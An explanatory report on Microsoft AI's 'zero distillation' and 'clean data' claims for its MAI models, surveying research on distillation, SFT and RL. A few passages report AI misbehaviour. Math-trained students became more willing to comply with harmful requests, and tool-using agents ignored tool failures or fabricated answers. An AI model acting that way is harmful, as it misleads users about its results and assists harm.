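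To reduce the amount of AI-written text in its web data, Microsoft AI scored pages with its own AI-content detector, inspected sites by hand, and excluded sites with a lot of it. Because the filter excludes whole sites, an AI-written article on a mostly human-written site can get through, and human writing on an excluded site is lost. Kili Technology points out that Microsoft gives no accuracy figures for the detector.

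Code may be a bigger gap, because it made up more than half of the training tokens and the public GitHub code runs to June 2025, when coding assistants were already common. Microsoft describes filters that remove GitHub files produced by conventional programming tools, but it doesn't describe any that detect AI-generated code there.

Microsoft's exclusion of huggingface.co is weaker evidence than it looks of care to keep model-written text out of the training data. Microsoft removed the site and its mirrors mainly to keep out published test questions, and it called its methods for doing that "imperfect". Still, the site hosts many datasets of model-written answers, so removing it would have helped keep those out too.

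Under the swapping test, training on other models' text that happens to be on the web counts as inheritance, though it is diffuse and no developer can now avoid it completely. Microsoft's claim about third-party distillation can still be true, because it concerns teacher models the company chose, but the stronger claim that the model learned only from people would be false.

### The dispute over "clean" data

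Microsoft did make something close to that stronger claim at first. Its original announcement of 2 June 2026, preserved on a mirror of Microsoft AI's page, described the training data as "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed" and as "appropriately licensed, with AI-generated content excluded from pre-training".

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) initially wondered whether these Microsoft models could be the first generally useful coding models trained without an unlicensed copy of the web. After reading the technical report, he concluded that they had the same licensing problems as other major models. Microsoft's own crawler had collected about 1.2 trillion pages, too many to license from their owners. The company also added pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and kept 24.2 billion of them after filtering and removing duplicates.

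The technical report describes the data more carefully, as a mixture of "publicly available and licensed" material. Microsoft says its crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which site owners can ask crawlers to stay away. The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* objects that this puts the burden of opting out on site owners. It suggests that Microsoft is relying on fair use, an exception in US copyright law that may or may not cover AI training, which is still in dispute. It adds that other AI companies do the same, so its complaint is about Microsoft's advertising.

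Microsoft revised the announcement on 8 June. Microsoft AI's new version describes the datasets as "clean, traceable, and enterprise-grade" and omits the statement that AI-generated content was excluded. The revised text gives no reason for the changes.

The company also edited *Building a hill-climbing machine*, its announcement of the seven-model family. Suleyman (2026) originally wrote that all the models had climbed "from the bottom with zero distillation". The revised version replaces that phrase with a statement that Microsoft doesn't distil from other labs. It also changes "We train from scratch" to "We train our reasoning models from scratch", which leaves open whether the image, voice and transcription models were also trained from scratch. One paragraph still calls the datasets "appropriately licensed".

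Avoiding distillation does not guarantee that a model's training data is licensed, although Suleyman linked the two in the Microsoft keynote transcribed in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026). He said that zero distillation was critical "because it means" the model has a commercially licensed data lineage. But a developer could avoid distillation and still train on a human-written novel scraped without permission. Training on model outputs bought under a suitable contract would also be distillation, even though the outputs were licensed.

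"Traceable" is easier to defend, at least for Microsoft, which presumably knows where its data came from. Customers can trace less, because the company withholds the full list of datasets and providers, citing privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons, and doesn't name the models that graded and wrote its RL tasks. The missing model names may matter as much as the missing list to a customer who wants to know what shaped the model.

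### What other developers do

Developers can distill without using a competitor's model. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), which surveys recent models based largely on their developers' technical reports, finds that distillation is widely used, mostly with teacher models that the developers trained themselves.

| Model | Teacher | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (Google) | A large instruction-tuned model, presumably Google's own | Improve a smaller model |
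| Smaller Qwen3 models (Alibaba) | A larger Qwen3 model | Improve smaller models |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (DeepSeek) | DeepSeek-R1 | Teach small Qwen and Llama models to reason |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | An expert for each domain | Merge the experts |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | Experts in several domains | Merge the experts |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | More than ten specialists | Merge the specialists |
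| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | Earlier versions of the model | Recover skills lost in later training |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | The same model, shown a hint | Get the hinted behaviour without the hint |

Developers of newer models most commonly train separate experts with RL and then distil them into one model, much as Microsoft did. They train the experts separately because skills from one stage of training tend to fade during the next. The teachers are usually the same size as the student and start from the same base model. Hugging Face reports that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Nvidia merge their experts with on-policy distillation, while Microsoft used SFT on its specialists' traces, arguably an older form of imitation.

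DeepSeek-R1-Distill is unusual because DeepSeek supplied the teacher but used open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta as students. The resulting models inherited their initial parameters from Alibaba or Meta and their style of reasoning from DeepSeek. Thinking Machines went further and used Alibaba models as both teacher and student.

In none of the eight cases is the teacher a competitor's closed model, and all the developers use distillation. Neither fact is strong evidence about the industry as a whole. The survey's purpose was to collect examples of distillation, so it would have left out a developer that used none. A developer that had breached a competitor's terms by copying its model would be unlikely to disclose this in a technical report.

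### Whether an in-house teacher escapes the objection

Three of the four premises behind Microsoft's argument are about imitation itself: that it transfers less than it seems to, that it fails in new situations, and that it limits later RL. If these premises are true, they should apply whether the teacher model is Microsoft's own or a competitor's. MAI-Thinking-1 got much of its science and coding ability by copying the traces of Microsoft's own specialist models. "Learned, not inherited" therefore describes how those skills first arose at Microsoft, but the released model inherited many of them from the specialists.

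Microsoft AI has some evidence that too much copying does harm even when a developer copies its own models. When it used self-distillation to restart a run, using far more than about a million traces helped little and risked narrowing the range of the model's outputs, which would leave RL less to explore. Traces from only the final version of the teacher also led to weaker results once RL resumed than traces from several strong versions. This resembles the fourth premise, but the problems came from the amount and variety of the copied text, and no competitor's model was involved.

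The remaining premise, that a student stays tied to its teacher's design choices, does change when the teacher is in-house. The student is still tied to those choices, but its own developer made them, and that control over the teacher is a real advantage. If Microsoft dislikes a habit in its science specialist, it can change the reward and retrain the specialist, and it can look up which tasks produced the habit. A developer copying from Claude or GPT can discard the outputs it dislikes, but it can't retrain the teacher, and it may not find out why the habit is there.

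A developer has that control only as far back as its records go. DeepSeek trained each of V4's experts with SFT before RL. If another company's model had written some of the SFT examples, the experts would be in-house teachers, but they could still pass on what they inherited from that model to the merged model. The same is true of a specialist whose preferences came from an outside judge. Microsoft says it used no third-party distillation at any stage, which covers the first possibility, but it doesn't name its judges, so the second remains open.

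## What distillation transfers and what it saves

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, May 2023) is the best early evidence for Microsoft's position, because it supports the premise that imitation transfers less than it seems to. Two months earlier, human and AI judges had rated Alpaca and Vicuna close to OpenAI's models. The paper tested whether imitation models that did well with such judges had gained any ability.

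### ChatGPT's imitators

The team fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's text. Most experiments used a broad dataset made up mainly of conversations that users had posted online. A narrow dataset contained 6,000 short factual questions and answers, which ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found on Wikipedia.

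About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But training on the broad dataset did not improve scores on any benchmark the team tried, whether for general knowledge, factual recall or programming. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 before any fine-tuning to 15 after training on the broad dataset, while ChatGPT scored 31.

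The crowd workers seem to have been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also wrote a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT did when it answered again (83%). The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the best imitator explained how one kind of RL algorithm improves on another. Its answer had an overview, a list of differences and a summary, like ChatGPT's, but the content was wrong throughout. GPT-4 showed the same pattern as the crowd workers when it acted as judge, which also casts doubt on Vicuna's "90% of ChatGPT's quality".

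Gudibande and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that a model gets most of its knowledge in pre-training, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present what it already knows. Their imitation data was roughly a thousandth the size of the pre-training data, too little to supply the knowledge the base model lacked. Switching to a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

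So the premise holds for broad imitation of chat answers, but the same study found an exception. Training on the narrow dataset raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions from 20 to 27, closing 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. Imitation did transfer the kind of knowledge the examples covered. The difficulty was covering everything, and the team concluded that a developer would need either an enormous, more varied dataset or a better base model. By early 2025 developers had better base models and a new kind of text to imitate.

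### DeepSeek's comparison

The new kind of text was the long reasoning trace. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) first trained a very large model with RL and no example traces, much as Microsoft did later. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then built a more polished model, DeepSeek-R1, used it to generate 800,000 training examples, and trained smaller Qwen and Llama students on them with SFT but no RL.

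DeepSeek tested whether a small model needed the teacher by running RL directly on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%. The distilled model also led by 57.2% to 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, and by smaller margins on a second mathematics test and on graduate-level science questions. These tests check answers against a key or run the model's code, so a confident tone doesn't raise the score.

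This is close to the experiment that Microsoft left out, and distillation clearly did better. The result shows that SFT on another model's text can transfer a lot of real skill. It doesn't settle how much further such a model could improve, because DeepSeek didn't then run RL on the distilled copy. DeepSeek also reports that students trained on good teacher outputs consistently beat students trained directly on human-written data, which counts against the view that model text is worse to imitate than human text.

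Distillation's advantage over RL is probably larger for smaller students, because RL can only reinforce successes that a model already produces, and a weak model produces few. DeepSeek's early attempts at RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve their AIME scores, because the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek had more success with Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released before the first reasoning models, so it had no reasoning traces to learn from. After RL, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. A 7-billion-parameter model from a newer Qwen generation scored 55.5% after distillation.

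DeepSeek's very large model scored higher with RL alone (77.9%) than the 32-billion-parameter student did with a teacher. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still take stronger base models and more RL. A university with a small model therefore has much more to gain from a teacher than Microsoft does with a 962-billion-parameter model.

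### What a reasoning trace contains

On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning on average and solved 61.8%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers without a long reasoning trace, wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

The extra tokens record work that a finished answer leaves out. R1 checks its steps, abandons approaches that fail, and tries others. A student trained only on polished solutions gets no examples of noticing a mistake and recovering from it, which it will need to do when it makes its own mistakes. Generating more text without this correction helps little. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 separate GPT-4o answers to each AIME problem, the score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%, because none of the answers built on the others.

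Microsoft AI found that including traces with wrong final answers in its self-distillation worked about as well as using only successful ones, which fits this account. If students mainly learned answers from traces, the wrong ones should have hurt their performance. They more likely learned how to work through a problem, which a failed attempt can also demonstrate.

This may be why the results from 2023 and 2025 look so different. Facts about Wikipedia topics have to be learned mostly one at a time, and a thousand examples about actors teach nothing about rivers. Checking one's work helps with nearly every hard problem, so a student can learn the habit from a limited set of examples and use it widely. AIME problems require few facts and a lot of checking. If this explanation is correct, Gudibande and colleagues were right about knowledge, but their result doesn't extend to reasoning.

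Microsoft's use of SFT to merge its three specialist models also counts against the premise that imitation transfers only the appearance of skill, since the merger would have failed if that were true.

### Skills that the traces leave out

A model that learns reasoning through distillation can still be weak in other areas. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes scores for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student and for an instruction-tuned model of the same size that Alibaba made from the same generation of Qwen.

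| Test | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Alibaba's instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 18.8 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 69.6 | 26.1 |
| Calling software tools (BFCL v3) | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| Following instructions over several turns and in several languages (Multi-IF) | 31.3 | 63.2 |

The distilled model was far better at reasoning, including on logic puzzles, but only half as good at keeping to instructions through a conversation. The two models were fine-tuned differently, and DeepSeek's examples may have contained too little practice at this, so distillation may not have destroyed the skill. The teacher had at least the simpler form of it. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, DeepSeek reports 83.3% for R1, while Alibaba measured 72.5% for the student. A version of the premise therefore holds, because a developer who judged the student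 by its AIME score would overestimate how much of R1's ability it had acquired.

Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReAD*, measured this narrowness under controlled conditions. They distilled a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into an 8-billion-parameter one, and each run used the whole token budget on a single ability, such as mathematics, coding or tool use. They tried budgets of 20 million, 80 million and 150 million tokens and tested eight abilities after every run. Training for one ability nearly always changed the others. As the budget grew, the gains on the target ability got smaller and the average harm to the other abilities increased.

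The harm is a real drawback of narrow distillation, but the shrinking gains are less worrying. Going from 20 million to 80 million tokens doubles the token budget twice, and going on to 150 million falls just short of a third doubling. If every doubling brought the same improvement, the second step should bring less than half as much as the first. Thinking Machines saw that pattern when it fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on another model's traces, and Microsoft AI saw it in RL. Diminishing returns per token are normal for both distillation and RL, and do not suggest that imitation has hit a ceiling.

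### Feedback on every token

Distillation is also more efficient than RL. RL gives one grade for a whole attempt, so the model has to make many attempts before training can separate the useful steps from the useless ones. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores each token the student writes, so an attempt of 10,000 tokens gets 10,000 scores.

Thinking Machines compares these training methods to ways of learning chess. RL is like playing without a coach and hearing only whether you won. SFT on a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of your own moves. According to Hugging Face, every developer in its 2026 survey gives some version of this reason for using on-policy distillation.

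Thinking Machines adds that RL uses most of its computation on search, trying strategies until one works. Once a strategy exists, the student can learn it directly and skip the failures that preceded it. The hardware in Microsoft's largest RL job fits that description. Of its 4,864 chips, 4,096 (84%) ran the model to generate attempts, and 768 updated the model's parameters.

Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using only mathematics and coding problems. Both runs started from the same model, which had already gone through SFT on teacher outputs.

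| Stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | Not reported |
| After RL | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than RL on all three tests with a tenth of the GPU hours. Yang and colleagues also report that it widened the range of problems the model could solve. They gave the model 64 attempts at each AIME problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. RL left that score unchanged at 90.0% for 2024 and 83.3% for 2025, while distillation raised them to 93.3% and 86.7%. But each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the improvement is one extra problem per year, which is too little to support a general claim about what RL cannot do.

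The comparison also includes no model trained without a teacher, since the one that went through RL had already learned from one. It shows that on-policy distillation is a better second step than RL when a strong teacher is available, which is a narrower finding than DeepSeek's. Alibaba could also use its teacher's full output probabilities, which a closed competitor would not provide.

Thinking Machines repeated the distillation half of the experiment in October 2025. It fine-tuned the Qwen3 8-billion-parameter base model on responses to 400,000 prompts, which brought its score on the 2024 AIME to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The company estimated that reaching 70% by SFT alone would need about 2 million prompts. On that estimate, on-policy distillation used one-ninth of the compute if somebody else had already produced the traces, and about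 one-thirtieth if the developer had to generate them. These ratios depend on extending a trend line to five times the data the company used. The company did not repeat the RL half, so the claim that distillation beats RL still relied on Alibaba's measurement in the Qwen3 report.

In a separate test, Thinking Machines ran RL on a base model to produce a teacher, then distilled that teacher back into the original base model. Before distillation, the student and teacher differed only in what RL had added, so nothing else could explain the student's gains. The student reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps, while RL had taken 70. Distillation also used shorter attempts and smaller batches, so overall it took 50 to 100 times less computation.

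The student came close to the teacher's level even when the company trained it on a single prompt, a calculus problem about a limit, which it attempted 5,120 times. Since one calculus problem can't teach the content of the AIME, the student must have been learning a general way of working that its base model could already carry out. The reasoning traces also suggest this.

This is strong evidence that imitation can transfer all of a skill that RL has produced, at least on this test. But the conditions were about as favourable as possible, because the two models started from the same parameters and the teacher scored every token. The saving also excludes the 70 steps of RL that first produced the skill in the teacher.

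More recently, Wu, Han and Cai reduce the compute further in *Lightning OPD* by calculating the teacher's scores in advance, so that the teacher doesn't have to run during training. They report 69.9% on the 2024 AIME for the same Qwen3 base model in 30 GPU hours, four times faster than the standard version. They also found that the SFT stage and the on-policy stage need the same teacher, because switching teachers biases the training in a way that calculating scores in advance cannot correct. This matters for third-party distillation because a developer might want to fine-tune on a closed model's text and then have an open-weight model do the scoring, which would mean switching teachers.

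### Teachers that return only text

Most of these efficiency results assume access to the teacher's probabilities. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, tested distillation without them on long tasks such as shopping, coding and building web pages. The student was a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, and the teacher was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which supplied only text. The average scores cover 640 tasks of five kinds, which the student attempted without help.

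The untrained student scored 45.3% and the teacher 80.7%. An RL method with no teacher raised the student to 54.2%, and the best of five earlier methods of on-policy distillation from text raised it to 51.2%. With 640 tasks, that three-point difference could easily be chance. But distillation didn't have the clear advantage it had in the Qwen3 experiment. On automated research tasks, both RL and the best of the five distillation methods left the student worse than before.

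Luo and colleagues' method, which combines a teacher with RL, did best, at 59.8%. During training, the student can stop at any point and ask the teacher a question in ordinary language. If the attempt succeeds with the teacher's advice, the system saves the full record. The student later tries the same task alone, while a second copy of the student, with the saved record in its context, scores each token. This restores token-by-token feedback without the teacher's probabilities, because the scores come from the student's own model.

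Luo and colleagues also trained a student with only RL and the advice, leaving out the scoring step. It scored 62.4% when it could consult the teacher and 47.5% when it could not, barely above its starting score. The student trained with the scoring step scored 61.4% with the teacher's help and 59.8% without it. This is the clearest case in the recent work of imitation that looks like competence only while the teacher is available, and the problem went away when the researchers trained the student to do the tasks unaided.

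The experiment is limited evidence about third-party distillation. Luo and colleagues designed the winning method and also ran the five methods they compared it with. None of those five was plain SFT on complete reasoning traces, which worked so well for DeepSeek. Even the winning method closed only about 41% of the gap between the student and the teacher, which may have as much to do with the student's size, 4 billion parameters, as with how it was trained.

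Long tasks may be hard for on-policy distillation even with full access to the teacher. According to research notes from April 2026 on the paper *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, the token-by-token signal is surprisingly brittle over long attempts, though the paper also proposes a fix. The large savings that Alibaba and Thinking Machines measured came from mathematics and coding problems, so they may not carry over to agents that work for hours.

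### What copying costs

A rough calculation shows why developers are still tempted to distill. It compares buying a million reasoning traces, about the number Microsoft AI needed for self-distillation, with running an RL job on as many chips as Microsoft's largest RL job used.

| | Buying traces | Running RL |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 1 million traces of 10,000 tokens each | 4,864 chips for 30 days |
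| Total | 10 billion tokens | 3.5 million chip-hours |
| Assumed price | $15 per million tokens | $4 per chip-hour |
| Cost | $150,000 | About $14 million |

The numbers of traces and chips come from Microsoft AI. The trace length is close to R1's average on competition problems. The 30 days and both prices are assumptions for illustration, since Microsoft AI doesn't give the job's length or cost. On these figures, RL costs about 93 times as much.

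The ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. Traces of long software tasks might run to 100,000 tokens each, which would raise the bill to $1.5 million and cut the ratio to about nine. Most developers also don't run RL on Microsoft's scale. At the same $4 an hour, the RL in the Qwen3 comparison would have cost about $72,000, less than half the price of the million traces, and the on-policy distillation about $7,200. For a small model, buying traces from a commercial service isn't necessarily cheaper. Developers save the most when their alternative is RL on thousands of chips.

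The developer also has to train the student on the traces it buys, but this adds little to the cost. Ten billion tokens is one three-thousandth of the 30 trillion that Microsoft AI used in pre-training. If pre-training a model of that size cost $100 million, one pass over the traces would cost about $33,000.

Neither column includes pre-training, because both routes need a base model. A developer can start from an open-weight model for free, but distillation does little to reduce the cost of pre-training its own. RL also requires tasks that can be graded reliably, such as Microsoft's 265,617 software exercises, and people to build them. Distillation requires prompts too, but it may not need much grading, since training on failed traces did little harm to Microsoft's student models.

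The biggest cost that the $150,000 leaves out is that of making the teacher, including the search that produced the skill. A developer that distils from its own model pays for both the teacher and the copy, and saves by spreading the teacher's cost over several students. If it distils from a competitor's model instead, the competitor has paid for the teacher and gets back only the price of the tokens. Diao and colleagues raise this commercial objection, which becomes stronger as distillation works better.

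The $150,000 may also buy less than the table suggests. The calculation assumes complete reasoning traces, but a developer copying a closed model such as Claude would train mostly on finished answers, the kind of text that worked poorly in 2023. Training on answers probably works better now because base models and the answers themselves have improved, but DeepSeek's success with full traces doesn't show how much better. A developer can get complete traces by paying for the chips to run an open-weight teacher such as R1, if an open-weight model is strong enough to be worth copying.

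## Whether imitators fail in unfamiliar situations

The distilled models that did so well on AIME problems had trained on a lot of similar mathematics. The third premise behind Microsoft's argument is that such models fail on tasks unlike those the teacher's outputs covered. The standard explanation is compounding error. A student trained by SFT learns from its teacher's text but has to continue its own text in use, so a small mistake can put it in a situation its training never covered. It is then more likely to make another mistake, and each one takes it further from its training data.

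### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how bad this can get. They worked with programs that learned a racing game and *Mario Bros.* by copying an expert's controls. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert at a fraction ε of steps, measured in situations that the expert gets into. If the task has T steps, and each costs between 0 and 1, the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most:

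εT²

The square appears because there are T chances to go wrong, and each wrong turn can spoil up to T steps.

Later that year, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed how to do better. In their method, DAgger, the learner acts for itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. The learner trains on these labels together with all the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats. If a learner's error rate is ε in situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most:

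uεT

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On-policy distillation uses the same idea, with the teacher model as the expert.

With an error rate of 1%, a task of 100 steps and u = 1, the bound for plain imitation is 0.01 × 100² = 100, and the bound for training on the learner's own situations is 0.01 × 100 = 1. If the learner has an independent 1% chance of deviating at each step, it completes all 100 steps without deviating about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366).

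At these values the bound of 100 rules nothing out, because a hundred steps that cost at most 1 each can't cost more than 100 in total. Even if the first deviation made that step and every later one cost the full 1, the expected total would be about 37, because the first deviation often comes late or not at all. The bound is more informative when errors are rarer. At an error rate of 0.1% it is 10, and the expected total for the same task would be about 5.

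The figure of 1 assumes that the expert could easily repair any single mistake. If a mistake is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of plain imitation. The comparison also uses the same ε in both formulas, although a learner may find it harder to match the expert in the messy situations it creates for itself.

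### Why the worst case need not happen

Both bounds cover every task that meets their assumptions, including tasks where a learner that makes one mistake gets everything after it wrong. A language model can usually still get some things right after a mistake, because its pre-training data includes plenty of flawed and corrected text.

Plain imitation also has better guarantees than the original result suggests. The older analysis limits the error rate per step and multiplies it by the worst damage an error can do. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed the whole sequence of steps at once. They showed that if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's shortfall is at most proportional to R × log|Π| / n. R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of strategies the learner can choose from, and n is the number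 of demonstrations. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals the number of steps, T, so the shortfall grows with T rather than T². Without further assumptions, consulting the expert during training cannot improve on this in general.

The proof requires the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses, and a learner that can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. A small student often can't represent a much larger teacher's behaviour exactly. Language models also usually draw their tokens at random, and Foster and colleagues found that T² growth can return in the worst case when the expert acts at random. So the result shows that imitation doesn't have to compound errors badly, but it doesn't guarantee that a distilled model will avoid this.

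A language model's own mistakes do raise its later error rate to some extent, as the theory of compounding errors predicts. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning first, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. The team then planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, even those with more than 200 billion parameters.

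The effect disappeared when Sinha and colleagues switched on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They suggest that RL may train a model to succeed at the task rather than continue the text in front of it, or that these models may work out each turn afresh because they don't see their earlier reasoning. Alibaba distilled its smaller Qwen3 models from larger ones, so a student may not need much RL of its own to get this protection.

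The error rate also matters. If errors are independent and the model never corrects one, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing about 690. A student model with a better teacher could therefore complete more steps before its first mistake than one trained with a safer method.

### Memorising and generalising

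The best-known experiment in favour of the premise comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already gone through some SFT, then trained one copy further with SFT and another with RL, using equal computation. In one task, the model had to make 24 by doing arithmetic with the values of four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through a city, which used compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

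With text descriptions of the cards, RL raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In navigation, RL raised the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%. RL also did better than SFT when the test changed the colour of the cards or moved to other cities. On routes around the world, RL raised the success rate of the model trained on New York streets from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. That test had only 18 routes, so SFT's decline was one route, but RL's gain of 11 routes is hard to attribute to chance.

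The SFT examples contained optimal answers, with no failed attempts or corrections. During RL the model could try again after feedback, which contributed to RL's advantage. RL improved success under the new card rule by 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only half a point with one round. RL failed completely on a Llama model that had not gone through SFT first, because the model's answers were too disorganised to score.

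In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure and looked for its cause. They trained models on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training prompts always called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When a test prompt renamed the moves, success fell to zero. But when the team scored the same answers using the old names, a Qwen model succeeded 93% of the time. The model could solve the puzzles but ignored the prompt's names for the moves, which had never changed in training.

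The remedy was to vary the names during training. The table gives success rates for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Training in Sokoban | Original names (%) | Random symbols as names (%) | Larger grid and a second box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers, fixed names | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT on answers, varied names | 91 | 84 | 9 |
| SFT on reasoning traces, fixed names | 100 | 22 | 28 |
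| SFT on reasoning traces, varied names | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 55 | 10 |

Varied prompts fixed the problem with new names, and reasoning traces helped with harder puzzles. Chu and colleagues had also varied their SFT data by adding failed attempts and feedback, and they blamed SFT itself when that didn't help. But all of their examples used the same card rule, so their data lacked the kind of variety that mattered most in Lin and colleagues' experiment.

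The traces came from a newer Qwen model that the team had trained with RL on each game. The team also used them to train a Llama model, which is third-party distillation, and that student scored 99% with random symbols. A Llama model trained with RL scored only 43% even with the original names, so the RL runs may have been poorly tuned. The study also covers only two games, but it shows that a student trained to imitate another developer's model can cope with changed instructions.

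### From mathematics to other subjects

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested a larger change of subject. They trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B, then evaluated them on code, science and other tasks. After one pass through the examples, where many earlier studies would have stopped, a 14-billion-parameter student had improved at mathematics, gained little on code and science, and become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it was better than the base model on all of these. Results were similar when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces.

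The team also varied the examples. These are the scores of the 14-billion-parameter model after eight passes:

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, with reasoning traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Same answers, without the traces | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
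| Same problems, human-written solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Arithmetic game, with reasoning traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The most striking result is in the last row, where traces from a game about reaching a target number with basic arithmetic made the student better at coding and science, though the traces contained neither. The student presumably learned to search, check and backtrack, which fits the earlier explanation of why reasoning traces transfer so much more than factual answers do.

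Training on the human-written solutions made the model worse at everything in the table. These solutions were short and sometimes skipped steps, so they are a poor sample of human reasoning, but they show that training on human writing can also lead to bad generalisation. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the data, and tries to close the gap between RL and SFT in models that handle images by filtering their SFT examples.

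In a separate comparison, Ren and colleagues trained the same base model with RL on the same problems for the same number of updates. The SFT model did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on other tests were mixed. This contradicts the idea that an imitator must generalise worse. It doesn't show that SFT is the better method, because they didn't match the total computation and a better reward might have helped RL.

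Two of their findings support a weaker form of the premise. A student with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse on every test, yet its answers remained long, which suggests that it had copied the look of reasoning without the substance. Training on traces also made the larger students more likely to comply with harmful requests. The share of responses that argued against refusing, for instance by calling the request educational, rose from 6.3% in the base model to 67.3%, but only to 31.0% when the team removed the traces. The training problems were all mathematics, so the students seem to have carried their persistence in solving problems over to requests they should have refused.

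### Changed tools and long tasks

Agents face more disruption than models answering exam questions, because tools break and interfaces change. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) used either SFT or RL to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use tools for address searches and calculations. Both versions became nearly perfect in the original setting but got worse when the team changed the tools.

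The SFT model's performance usually dropped more than the RL model's. When a tool's reply included an instruction to use a different tool, the SFT model tended to carry on as though the call had succeeded, while the RL model switched. Both did badly when the order of two tools was reversed. When a necessary tool failed and had no substitute, the SFT model ignored the error. The RL model acknowledged it but still made up an answer, probably because every training task had been solvable and the reward never favoured refusing.

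The team then replaced 30% of the SFT examples with disturbed ones that showed how to respond correctly to renamed tools, unexpected replies and fatal errors. The first three rows below show how many percentage points each model's accuracy changed from its score in the original setting.

| Change in the test | Before training | SFT on clean examples | SFT with disturbed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
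| Familiar tool name, but the description forbids its use | −29.8 | −50.4 | −4.1 |
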